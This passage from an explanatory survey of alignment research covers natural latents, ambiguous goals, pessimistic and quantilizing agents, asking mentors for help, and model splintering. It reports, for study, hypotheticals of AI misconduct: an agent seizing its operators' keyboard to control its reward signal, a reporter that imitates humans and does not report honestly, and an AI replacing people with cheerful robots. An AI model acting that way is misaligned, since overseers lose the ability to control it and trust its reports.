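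No method worked reliably. On a set of political claims, most methods identified a claim's political leaning, even though the prompt asked about its truth. In another test, the experimenters mixed school maths problems with political questions about values, which have no factual answer. The methods should have given the political answers middling scores, but one ended up classifying every liberal answer as correct. These experiments used two versions of Llama 3.1, which are weak by current standards, so stronger models might do better. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because the methods are most useful where people can't check the answers.

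Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which turns a language model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into text. The text can be wrong; for example, it may name a particular king when the input mentioned only a dynasty. Nobody can observe the model's actual beliefs to check the text against them, so a convincing explanation might be a translation of what the model represents or only a plausible guess.

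### Natural latents

Christiano and colleagues assume that each human concept corresponds to some function of the AI's variables, and look for a way to train a reporter that computes it. Wentworth and Lorell ask when such a function is certain to exist. To answer this, they consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of space or two periods of time. Each agent explains the connection between the two parts with a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses.

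The theorem uses two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once an agent knows Λ, learning about one part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough by itself to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, because only the bias connects them. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because each patch shows the colour. A latent that is both mediating and redundant is called a natural latent.

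Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate between X₁ and X₂, since the agents use them to explain how the two are connected. They then prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is also redundant, and therefore natural.

One half of the proof shows that a natural latent always translates. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Alice's latent therefore has only one value for each value of Bob's, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

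For the other half, suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. This counts as an explanation of the connection because once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ and therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

So if Alice and Bob each use a natural latent over the same two parts of the world, each latent determines the other. They could then use the same word for both, but they would still have to discover which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

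Temperature is the main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two well-separated regions is enough for a very good estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, explains why it also mediates between the regions. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so information about the details soon becomes useless. Only the total energy (or the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. This depends on the gas and not on who is studying it, so it would hold for an alien or a superintelligence. It may also help explain why people could keep the concept of heat after learning that heat is the motion of particles.

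### A coin with an unknown bias

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If the mediation condition holds with error ε_med and the redundancy condition with error ε_red, Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

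Their worked example has one person, Carol, and a coin with an unknown bias. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median result, in effect the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates with no error. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because Carol can read it directly from that batch and can usually guess it from the second. On average, the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of this comes from biases close to one half, where heads or tails could easily be the majority. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful range runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. This range covers 6% of the possible biases, and the median is uncertain by up to about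 one bit there, which gives roughly 0.06 bits.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two batches leaves any doubt about the median, so a more careful count of the errors halves this limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median, calculated directly for someone who knows the bias exactly, is about 0.04 bits.

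The median isn't a natural latent, because it does not mediate. If Carol knows only that heads won in the first batch, finding out that it won by 900 to 100 should still lead her to expect about 900 heads in the second. An agent that tracked only the median could not recover the bias, even though the bias is nearly always enough to work out the median.

This is encouraging for human values, because we mainly need to translate in one direction. An AI must be able to work out the values of human concepts, but people don't need to be able to express everything in the AI's model. As in the coin example, it is enough for the human concept to be redundant and the AI's latent to mediate.

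### How much the guarantee covers

The theorem applies only where the two agents make the same predictions. This is a serious restriction for an agent changing its model, because the new model usually replaces the old one by predicting better. The guarantee can still cover the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. For instance, the atomic and nuclear models agree about the structure and hardness of an ordinary diamond, so a concept based on those properties could carry over. But only the nuclear model predicts that carbon-14 decays, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond.

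The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth had warned in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that its guarantee may not hold when two agents' predictions agree only approximately. A human and an advanced AI are unlikely to agree more closely than that on anything complicated.

Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one must be something that X₁ and X₂ each determine completely, and it must account for the whole connection between them. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two neighbouring towns, and the towns have the same weather on nine days out of ten. Neither town's weather determines anything about the other's with certainty, so the only redundant latent is a constant, which doesn't explain why the towns usually match. Using one town's weather as the latent would explain the match, but knowing the second town's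 weather would still leave about half a bit of uncertainty about the first town's. Larger samples sometimes help. Wentworth and Lorell compare batches of die rolls instead of single rolls, because one roll reveals little about a die's bias while 500 reveal a good deal.

Redundancy is a demanding condition for many things that people care about. Nothing outside the sealed box from the discussion of de Blanc's method reveals whether it holds gold or lead, so its contents cannot be redundant over the things an agent can observe. The hidden genocide comes closer to meeting the condition. Although it doesn't show up in the AI's pictures, it leaves evidence in many places, such as graves in one district and missing families in another. If people and an AI made the same predictions about those places, the concept could well translate. A single person's private suffering leaves much less evidence,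 so the theorem may not help there.

Even when a translation must exist, someone still has to find it. The theorem places no limit on how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's might be, and ARC's first penalty failed because translation could be more complicated than imitation. The theorem also doesn't identify which natural latent a person means. People's beliefs about the diamond could be as natural as its location, since what they say and what they do both provide evidence of those beliefs. If so, naturalness wouldn't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator.

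The theorem may be too strict in one respect. Alice needs a natural latent only because Bob might use all of X₁ as his latent. A real AI would have little reason to do that, so concepts that don't meet the theorem's conditions may often translate in practice, though without a guarantee.

According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, this is common. The hypothesis is that a short summary of each part of the world contains nearly everything that matters to distant parts, that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so Wentworth and Lorell argue that they must already have found most of the likely meanings. Researchers have also found many recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to represent things in similar ways.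 These findings are reasonable evidence for the hypothesis about ordinary concepts in current systems, but weaker evidence about the concepts of a much more capable AI, or about concepts such as fairness. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) criticises the optimistic view that any sufficiently capable intelligence must divide the world up as we do.

Wentworth and Lorell list several unsolved problems. Natural latents identify which information passes between parts of a system, but not how a mind should represent it. For example, natural latents might show that temperature and pressure belong in a theory of gases without giving the gas law that relates them. Wentworth and Lorell also don't know how to go from a summary back to realistic low-level detail, or why diagrams of parts joined by wires or arrows suit so many different systems. They understand even less about how a neural network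 comes to represent the structure of its environment. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* they describe natural latents as a foothold and say they are looking for the next one.

Condensation, a newer theory by Sam Eisenstat, has similar aims. Demski's *Condensation*, which introduced it to a wider audience, compares its goals and methods to those of natural latents. The theory treats concepts somewhat like books in a well-catalogued library, so that each question requires only a few of them. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, it too starts from agreement on a few things, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and tries to show that the agents will then share many abstract concepts.

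### Love, honesty and chairs

A commenter on the 2025 update accepts that natural abstractions exist but doubts that they include the concepts needed for human values. Love and humour, and probably consciousness, may be natural only for minds built like ours. The commenter adds that even an AI that started with the same concepts could extend them quite differently than people would, because how people's values change as they learn and reflect also seems to depend on how human minds work.

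The theorem gives a partial answer. If someone's love for a friend shows in both their letters and their hospital visits, an AI that can explain the connection between the two must have the relevant information, whatever kind of mind it has. But it might not treat love as a single concept, or might find it useful only for predicting people. The theorem also doesn't address the commenter's worry about how an AI would extend such concepts.

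Wentworth and Lorell's broader plan also requires engineers to find a suitable concept inside an AI and direct the AI's planning towards that concept. Another commenter doubts that a mind has one place where its goal is written. It may be possible to get a person to work on a maths problem for ten minutes, but it is much harder to see what small change to their brain would make that problem their life's purpose. Their habits, principles and other interests would soon take over again. A third commenter replies that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, as when they imagine what someone else should do, so at least some of their planning ability doesn't depend on their own goals. This is a fair point about short tasks, but the engineers' redirection would have to last through many changes in the AI's model of the world.

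*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), written in June by someone learning the theory, criticizes the theory's examples as too easy. Wentworth and Lorell usually discuss gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The post proposes testing each new piece of mathematics on a set of concepts, much as programmers keep a set of tests for their software. The list includes balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general and a dog called Fido. It ends with monogamy and consciousness, which relate much less directly to states of matter. The post doesn't work through any of these examples.

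Its readers suggested harder cases. One was chairs, which include stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats. These have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, so an AI that never sits might have no reason to group them together. Another reader mentioned studies in which people tended to sort objects by shape, whereas dogs relied more on size and texture.

Honesty is more worrying, because designers want AIs to have it. One reader asked whether it is dishonest to put out an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home as food. Most people would say it isn't, apparently because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. If honesty applies only between agents that see each other as partners in communication, a superintelligent AI might regard people the way we regard ants. Others compared an ambush in war with using a white flag to lure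 enemies into a trap. Both are deceptive, but many people would hesitate to call the ambush dishonest. Using the white flag this way also abuses a signal that each side needs the other to trust.

One reader concluded that the word "dishonest" partly expresses disapproval, so whether an act counts as dishonest depends on whether people think it is wrong. An AI might still learn enough from people's behaviour to predict how they will use such a word. But applying it to a new kind of act, unlike applying the concept of temperature to a new case, would require a judgement about right and wrong.

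The post still expresses hope that some concepts are so useful that nearly all agents will learn them, and says that experiments will eventually settle the question. No experiment from 2026 appears to have tested whether any value-laden concept in a trained network meets the conditions for a natural latent.

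## Acting cautiously while the goal is ambiguous

An AI may be able to act well without knowing which reading of its goal is right. If a plan scores well under every reading, the AI can go ahead with it, and if it scores well under some readings and badly under others, the AI can leave it alone. The hedging agent in CoinRun used a simple version of this approach, maximising the average of its two candidate rewards. More cautious agents plan for the worst case, keep to familiar situations or hand difficult decisions to a person.

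### Averages, worst cases and zero points

Suppose an AI can't tell whether its goal is to count red things or to count cubes, and considers the two equally likely. It has three plans:

| Plan | "Red" score | "Cube" score | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An AI that maximises the average result across the two readings of the goal picks plan A, which achieves nothing if the goal was cubes. An AI that maximises the worst-case result picks plan C, which does moderately well on both readings.

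Adding 3 to every plan's "cube" score wouldn't change the behaviour of an AI that cared only about cubes, because it would still prefer B to C and C to A by the same margins. A also still has the highest average. But the worst-case scores are now 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so the cautious AI switches from C to A, even though the plans and the two possible goals are the same.

A worst-case rule therefore needs a reason for where it puts the zero on each scale. The AI could score each plan relative to a reference outcome, such as doing nothing. If doing nothing produces no red things and no cubes, the scores in the table are already relative to it. Adding 3 to every "cube" score then makes no difference, because it also adds 3 to the score for doing nothing. But the choice of reference can change which plan the AI picks. If the reference is plan B, the scores become (5, −4) for A, (0, 0)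 for B and (2, −2) for C, and the AI picks B. It will stay with the reference unless another plan beats it on every reading.

Averages have a different weakness. They depend on the units of the scores. Doubling every "cube" score doesn't change what a cube-counting AI would do, but it raises plan B's average to 4, so plan B wins.

Another cautious rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan on a given reading. Plan A's regrets are 0 for red and 4 for cubes, plan B's are 5 and 0, and plan C's are 3 and 2. The AI therefore picks C, and adding 3 to the "cube" scores changes none of these regrets. However, a plan that the AI would never choose can affect its decision. If a plan D becomes available that scores −10 for red and 8 for cubes, the largest regrets become 8 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 15 for D, so the AI switches from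 C to B.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests regret-based training methods on tasks that include mazes with keys and chests. In the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the mistaken one, an agent can reach at most three chests, so the experimenters treat carrying more than three keys as a sign that the agent overvalues collecting keys.

### The stated reward as evidence

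Designers usually test a reward function in a few environments and keep it if it leads to good behaviour there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants, but only in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the robot on maps with grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it.

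The method assumes that the reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts how often the robot encounters each feature, such as grass, and w gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights Alice states and w* the weights she really wants. If the robot followed w̃ in the training environment, it would produce some average feature counts φ̃. Alice is more likely to state w̃ if this behaviour is good by her true standard:

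P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(k w*·φ̃)

The number k is larger the better she is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(k w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Here P(w*) is the prior probability, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have stated. Z is hard to compute because each of its terms requires the robot to solve a planning problem. One approximation treats the stated reward as k demonstrations of the behaviour it leads to, then uses standard methods for inferring a reward from behaviour.

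Alice's training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she states, and the robot learns nothing about lava from her choice. If it initially assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 per step, those probabilities stay the same after it learns her stated reward. The average of these values is zero, so a robot that maximised expected reward would walk straight through the lava. To avoid this, the robot also needs a cautious way to plan.

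Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample possible sets of weights and have the robot choose the route with the best worst case across the sample. They tried taking the worst case once for the whole route and separately at each step, and the step-by-step version was much more robust. They suggest this is because the step-by-step version can use a different sampled set of weights for each type of terrain, so each type needs only one set that gives it a low reward, while the whole-route version needs a single set that gives all of them a low reward.

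They also ran into the zero-point problem. Shifting the features so that one action's features are all zero makes the robot choose that action unless another is better under every sampled reward. They considered three reference points:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the rewards.
- **The average feature counts from training.** The robot tries to match what it would have encountered there.
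- **The other available routes.** The robot compares each route with the total reward on offer under the same weights.

Using training averages as the zero point worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation, so this is a practical fix that doesn't justify using any one zero point in general.

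The main experiment used a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experimenters measured how often their robot entered lava, compared with one that took the stated reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava but had never seen any. In another version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, the new method reliably reduced visits to lava.

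Two harder versions gave the robot 50 numbers for each square and no feature for lava. When Alice fitted her reward directly to these numbers, the results were much like those in the simple versions. When she first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets and then assigned rewards to its outputs, every method did worse. The classifier had to label lava as one of those three categories, and sometimes labelled it a target, so the information that a square was strange could be lost before the robot judged whether the square was good.

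Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The robot also has to consider the right reward, or something close to it, as a possibility. If it represented terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in the terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants.

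### Pessimistic agents

Alice's robot is unsure what its reward is but knows how its world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an ideal agent that is unsure about both. It considers a large set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its total probability. It then finds the policy with the best worst case:

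maximise over policies π: min V(π, ν) over the models ν in this set

V(π, ν) is the reward that model ν predicts for policy π, with later rewards counting for less. An agent with β = 0.95 ignores only the least probable models, whose combined probability is less than 5%.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, who could be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

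Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns a reward of ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, as long as E is not too complicated for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

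1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. To see where c comes from, imagine a second model that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero for ever. The constant c is this model's prior probability divided by w. While E has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio between them. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the second model into account, and any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Its designers don't need to define E, or even to have thought of it.

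The required β can be extremely close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be one ten-millionth. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would make the agent much more confident of the true model. If this raised w to 0.5, 1 − β could be five in a million. But c doesn't increase with experience, and if the agent starts out favouring simple models, c will be very small for events that are complicated to describe.

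The zero point is less arbitrary here than in the three-plan example, because the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives, and every model that fits its experience must match the rewards so far. The drawback is that the goal is again about a signal. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent with two plausible models, one in which reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and one in which it depends on what someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent would expect little reward from doing so, because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally and don't claim to have settled the matter.

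The theorem also assumes that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. Its guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it no longer covers E once E has happened, even by accident. The exact agent would take too much computation to build, except with very simple sets of models. In an online post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

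*Safety cases for Pessimism* outlines a more practical version, in which an adversary looks for a bad world-model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. The post argues that the same method could solve eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's problem of getting an honest reporter. That is a bold claim, and it would require the adversary to be able to find the model that gives the honest account of the diamond.

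### When should an AI be cautious?

A quantilizer limits how hard an AI pursues its goal. It ranks the plans the AI might ordinarily choose by how well they score on that goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the AI chose at random from all of them. So if one in a million of these plans is disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous one, even if the disastrous plans all score very well on a mistaken goal. At q = 1 it picks at random from all the plans, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

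In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong objects that there is no principled way to choose q, or the β of a pessimistic agent. Results might be good until q falls below some critical value and then become terrible, or a much smaller q might still be harmless. Designers can't tell which is true without a full definition of their goal, which they lack. Armstrong asks what an AI should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. That depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one, which can't be determined from q or β.

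His alternative is to base the AI's caution on how much its model has splintered. The AI would pursue its goal normally while the natural readings of it agree, become cautious when they conflict, and become very cautious when they conflict a lot. In the three-plan example, the AI could score 5 on red things or 4 on cubes if it pursued each separately, an average of 4.5. Its best single plan for the mixture scores 2.5, so the measure of splintering is the difference, 2. Adding 3 to every "cube" score raises both the average and the mixture score by 1.5, so the measure stays at 2. The AI can therefore judge when to be cautious without settling the zero point, though it still needs comparable units.

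The AI also needs a rule that sets how cautious to be based on the measure of splintering. For example, the rule could weight the worst case by s, which rises with splintering, and the average by 1 − s. Plan A then scores 2.5(1 − s) and plan C always scores 2, so the AI switches to C once s is above 0.2. The choice of zero point matters again, because the rule uses worst-case scores.

The degree of splintering is a better guide to how cautious the AI should be than a fixed parameter, but it doesn't deal with the red button. Every sensible reading of the AI's goal may agree that nuclear war is terrible, so measured splintering would be low even though the AI is unsure what the button does. The AI needs a separate reason to be cautious about that factual uncertainty.

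Armstrong has also suggested penalising situations that the old model considered improbable. A reward learned from happy and sad people never had to take account of their being human, since they all were. An AI could satisfy it by replacing people with cheerful robots. To prevent this, Armstrong defines a feature-preserving reward:

R′(e) = (max R − R(e)) · log Q(e)

Q(e) is the probability of situation e under the old model, and max R is the highest reward of any situation in the old model. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely situations should score badly.

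The formula as written doesn't work, because the penalty vanishes when the reward is at its maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10. A world of happy people scores 9 and has a probability of 0.1, while a world of cheerful robots scores 10 and has a probability of one in a billion. Using natural logarithms, R′ is 1 × (−2.3) = −2.3 for the people and 0 × (−20.7) = 0 for the robots, so the AI makes robots. If a new situation scored 11 and was as improbable as the robots, the bracket would be −1 and the penalty would become a bonus of 20.7. Armstrong also suggests adding a multiple of R′ to the original reward, but that term still vanishes at the maximum.

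The sum R + α log Q keeps the penalty. With α = 0.1, the people score 8.8 and the robots 7.9. Someone has to choose α, which raises the same difficulty as choosing q or β.

Armstrong thinks even a working version would almost certainly be too restrictive. For example, the date is a feature, so anything after the end of training is improbable. He suggests training on more examples and letting designers exempt some features. They could let the date change, or tell a medical AI that brain activity matters and that normal digestion can vary. In his example, an AI learns to cure cancer from successfully treated patients, who live longer but also complain about pain and pay more taxes. The designers have to tell the AI which of these features to preserve, so they need to have thought of them first.

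In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong applies similar caution to human values. He considers a race of willing slaves. Once it exists, freeing its members might do them no good, and it isn't clear whether anyone should change what they want. But there is a good case for not creating such a race, especially if robots without consciousness could do the work. He proposes an automatic penalty for situations that separate features usually associated in a strong preference, as this one separates "slave" from "unwilling". Other preferences can outweigh the penalty. For example, ideas about sexuality have changed a great deal, and people may be happy with the result on reflection.

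Armstrong accepts that the penalty adds a bias towards the status quo. One reader applied a reversal test, asking whether people who already lived in a strange but happy world should change it into ours. Armstrong answered that he wants to work out the values people actually have, so he gives those values a special place. Another reader argued that the penalty follows from ordinary statistics. An AI that looks for the best of many strange situations will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated, whereas underestimating a situation only makes it miss an opportunity. Four years later, Armstrong said he believed he agreed. The statistical argument seems the better defence because it applies even to someone with no attachment to the status quo.

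### Asking for help

An AI can't work out which interpretation of its goal is right through caution alone. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear work surface and then finds a vase there. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut suggests that the robot should recognise this and ask.

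Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how much help an agent needs. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action, or at least the action the mentor would take. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Small risks add up, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes its payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

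The theory requires an assumption called local generalisation. If x and x′ are two inputs, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x costs at most L times the distance between them:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the payoff and m(x) is the mentor's action for x. In other words, advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for advice at a steady rate forever or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, so advice in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely never gets advice in most sections and has to guess there.

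The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then keeps a weight for each policy in the class (or in a finite approximation to it), asks the mentor at random times, and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Over T rounds with n-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

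Both the regret and the rate of asking therefore go to zero, but possibly very slowly. For a million rounds and one dimension, the two expressions give a regret of 0.01 and a question in 10% of rounds. With ten dimensions, they give a regret of 0.52 and a question in 72% of rounds. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated, but these figures are upper limits with the constants left out, so a real agent might do much better.

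Local generalisation also depends on how the agent represents its situation. If the agent records only size and shape, a carbon-14 diamond can count as very similar to an ordinary one. The theorem requires a representation in which advice transfers between similar inputs, so the representation must already include the features that matter. Plaut acknowledges that the approach needs perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic.

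*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment. The agent's average shortfall per round and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. This guarantee is weaker than one about the total chance of catastrophe, but it covers earning rewards as well as staying safe.

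An agent with no mentor could decline to act. In work that Plaut describes, Liaw and Plaut (2026) give an agent a safe fallback that always earns zero, which also supplies a justified zero point. The agent can also follow its trained policy, but in unfamiliar situations this might earn extremely negative rewards. Beyond a certain distance from its training, the agent always uses the fallback. Within that distance, it tries its policy but stops using it in any kind of situation where the results have clearly been bad. The distance is larger for an agent that will run for longer. Such an agent can do nearly as well as possible in the long run if rewards change smoothly with distance from training and each situation is an independent draw from the same distribution. A feature that suddenly reverses the value of an action would break the assumption that rewards change smoothly.

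Experiments have been less encouraging than the theorems. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help when the coin had moved. Help consistently improved the agent's performance. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin. In training, the agent could reach the coin by going right, so it didn't need to notice the coin. An agent that doesn't represent the coin can't detect a conflict between "go right" and "get the coin".

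Plaut also reports newer CoinRun results by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The two best methods were simple: asking when the probability of the agent's most likely action falls below a threshold, and asking at random with a fixed probability at each step. Several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Asking at random at each step works because an agent that has wandered for a long time has probably missed the coin. It would not help if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm, but going to the wall in CoinRun is harmless. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader benchmark for deciding when to ask for help, using agents that had no contact with the expert in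 training.

Language models can also act cautiously when told to. Plaut, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks and scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Instructions that listed when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Simply mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not compare these instructions with a general instruction to be safe, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.

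### The costs of caution

Every situation is new in some way. The first action after midnight tonight, for example, has no precedent, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would take seriously a model in which that action leads to zero reward forever. If the agent considers enough models like this, it will ask its mentor about everything. The arbitrary exceptions that complicate the detection of splintering are an even bigger problem here, because a worst-case rule disregards the probability of any reading it includes. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which Gaskett (2003) found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

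Stopping isn't always safe either. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation may kill the patient. A commenter on *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* asks about cases where every option is bad but doing nothing is clearly worse. The reply is that freezing forever would be a bad strategy for people and eventually for AIs, but that such strong caution is mainly meant for the period before people trust the AI. That is reasonable for an AI in a laboratory, but an AI that already runs something important needs a fallback designed for its task, such as landing the aircraft it is flying.

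An AI can also be too bold because the right reading is missing from its list. In the three-plan example, plan C is safe only if the designers meant red things or cubes. If they wanted palladium and plan C uses up the factory's supply, the AI won't detect the harm by checking the worst case over those two readings. Adding readings makes this less likely but increases the risk of paralysis, so a designer has to judge which readings are plausible enough to include.

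Asking for help has problems even when there is a reliable person to ask. People may not be able to answer quickly enough or supervise enough AIs, and Plaut notes that companies may deploy AIs without adequate supervision. An AI that is certain of a mistaken goal would also have no reason to ask. Plaut proposes training AIs to be uncertain about their goals from the start, so that asking helps them achieve those goals.

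The concepts in cautious instructions can also splinter. "Do nothing" is clear for a robot that moves around a grid of squares. For an AI that has managed a power station for years, it could mean leaving the controls as they are, continuing to adjust them as usual or shutting the station down. The AI may have treated the first two as the same thing during quiet periods in training, when the controls needed no adjustment, but in an emergency it may have to choose between them.

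## How far the tests reach and what language models show

Most of the experiments described so far show an agent something new, such as a coin in an unexpected place, a patch of lava or a tank on a dark day. In the diamond story, the agent's surroundings stay the same but its model of them changes. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about the second kind of change from tests of the first. They also disagree about whether language models, which have learned human concepts from huge amounts of text, already apply those concepts to new cases well enough to make the problem less pressing.

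### Strange inputs and changed models

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, raised the first issue in a discussion of model splintering. His example is a classifier that learns from small colour pictures of black cats and white dogs, and so tells the animals apart by colour. It then receives pictures of white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas. These pictures are outside its training distribution, but the classifier still has the same features, which are the possible pictures and the labels "cat" and "dog", and the same probabilities connecting them.

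Holtman therefore suggests that a learning system causes its own splintering, whereas going out of distribution happens to it. Alternatively, one could say that splintering has two possible causes: strange inputs and certain updates to the model. He thinks some of Armstrong's measures would detect both causes and others only the updates.

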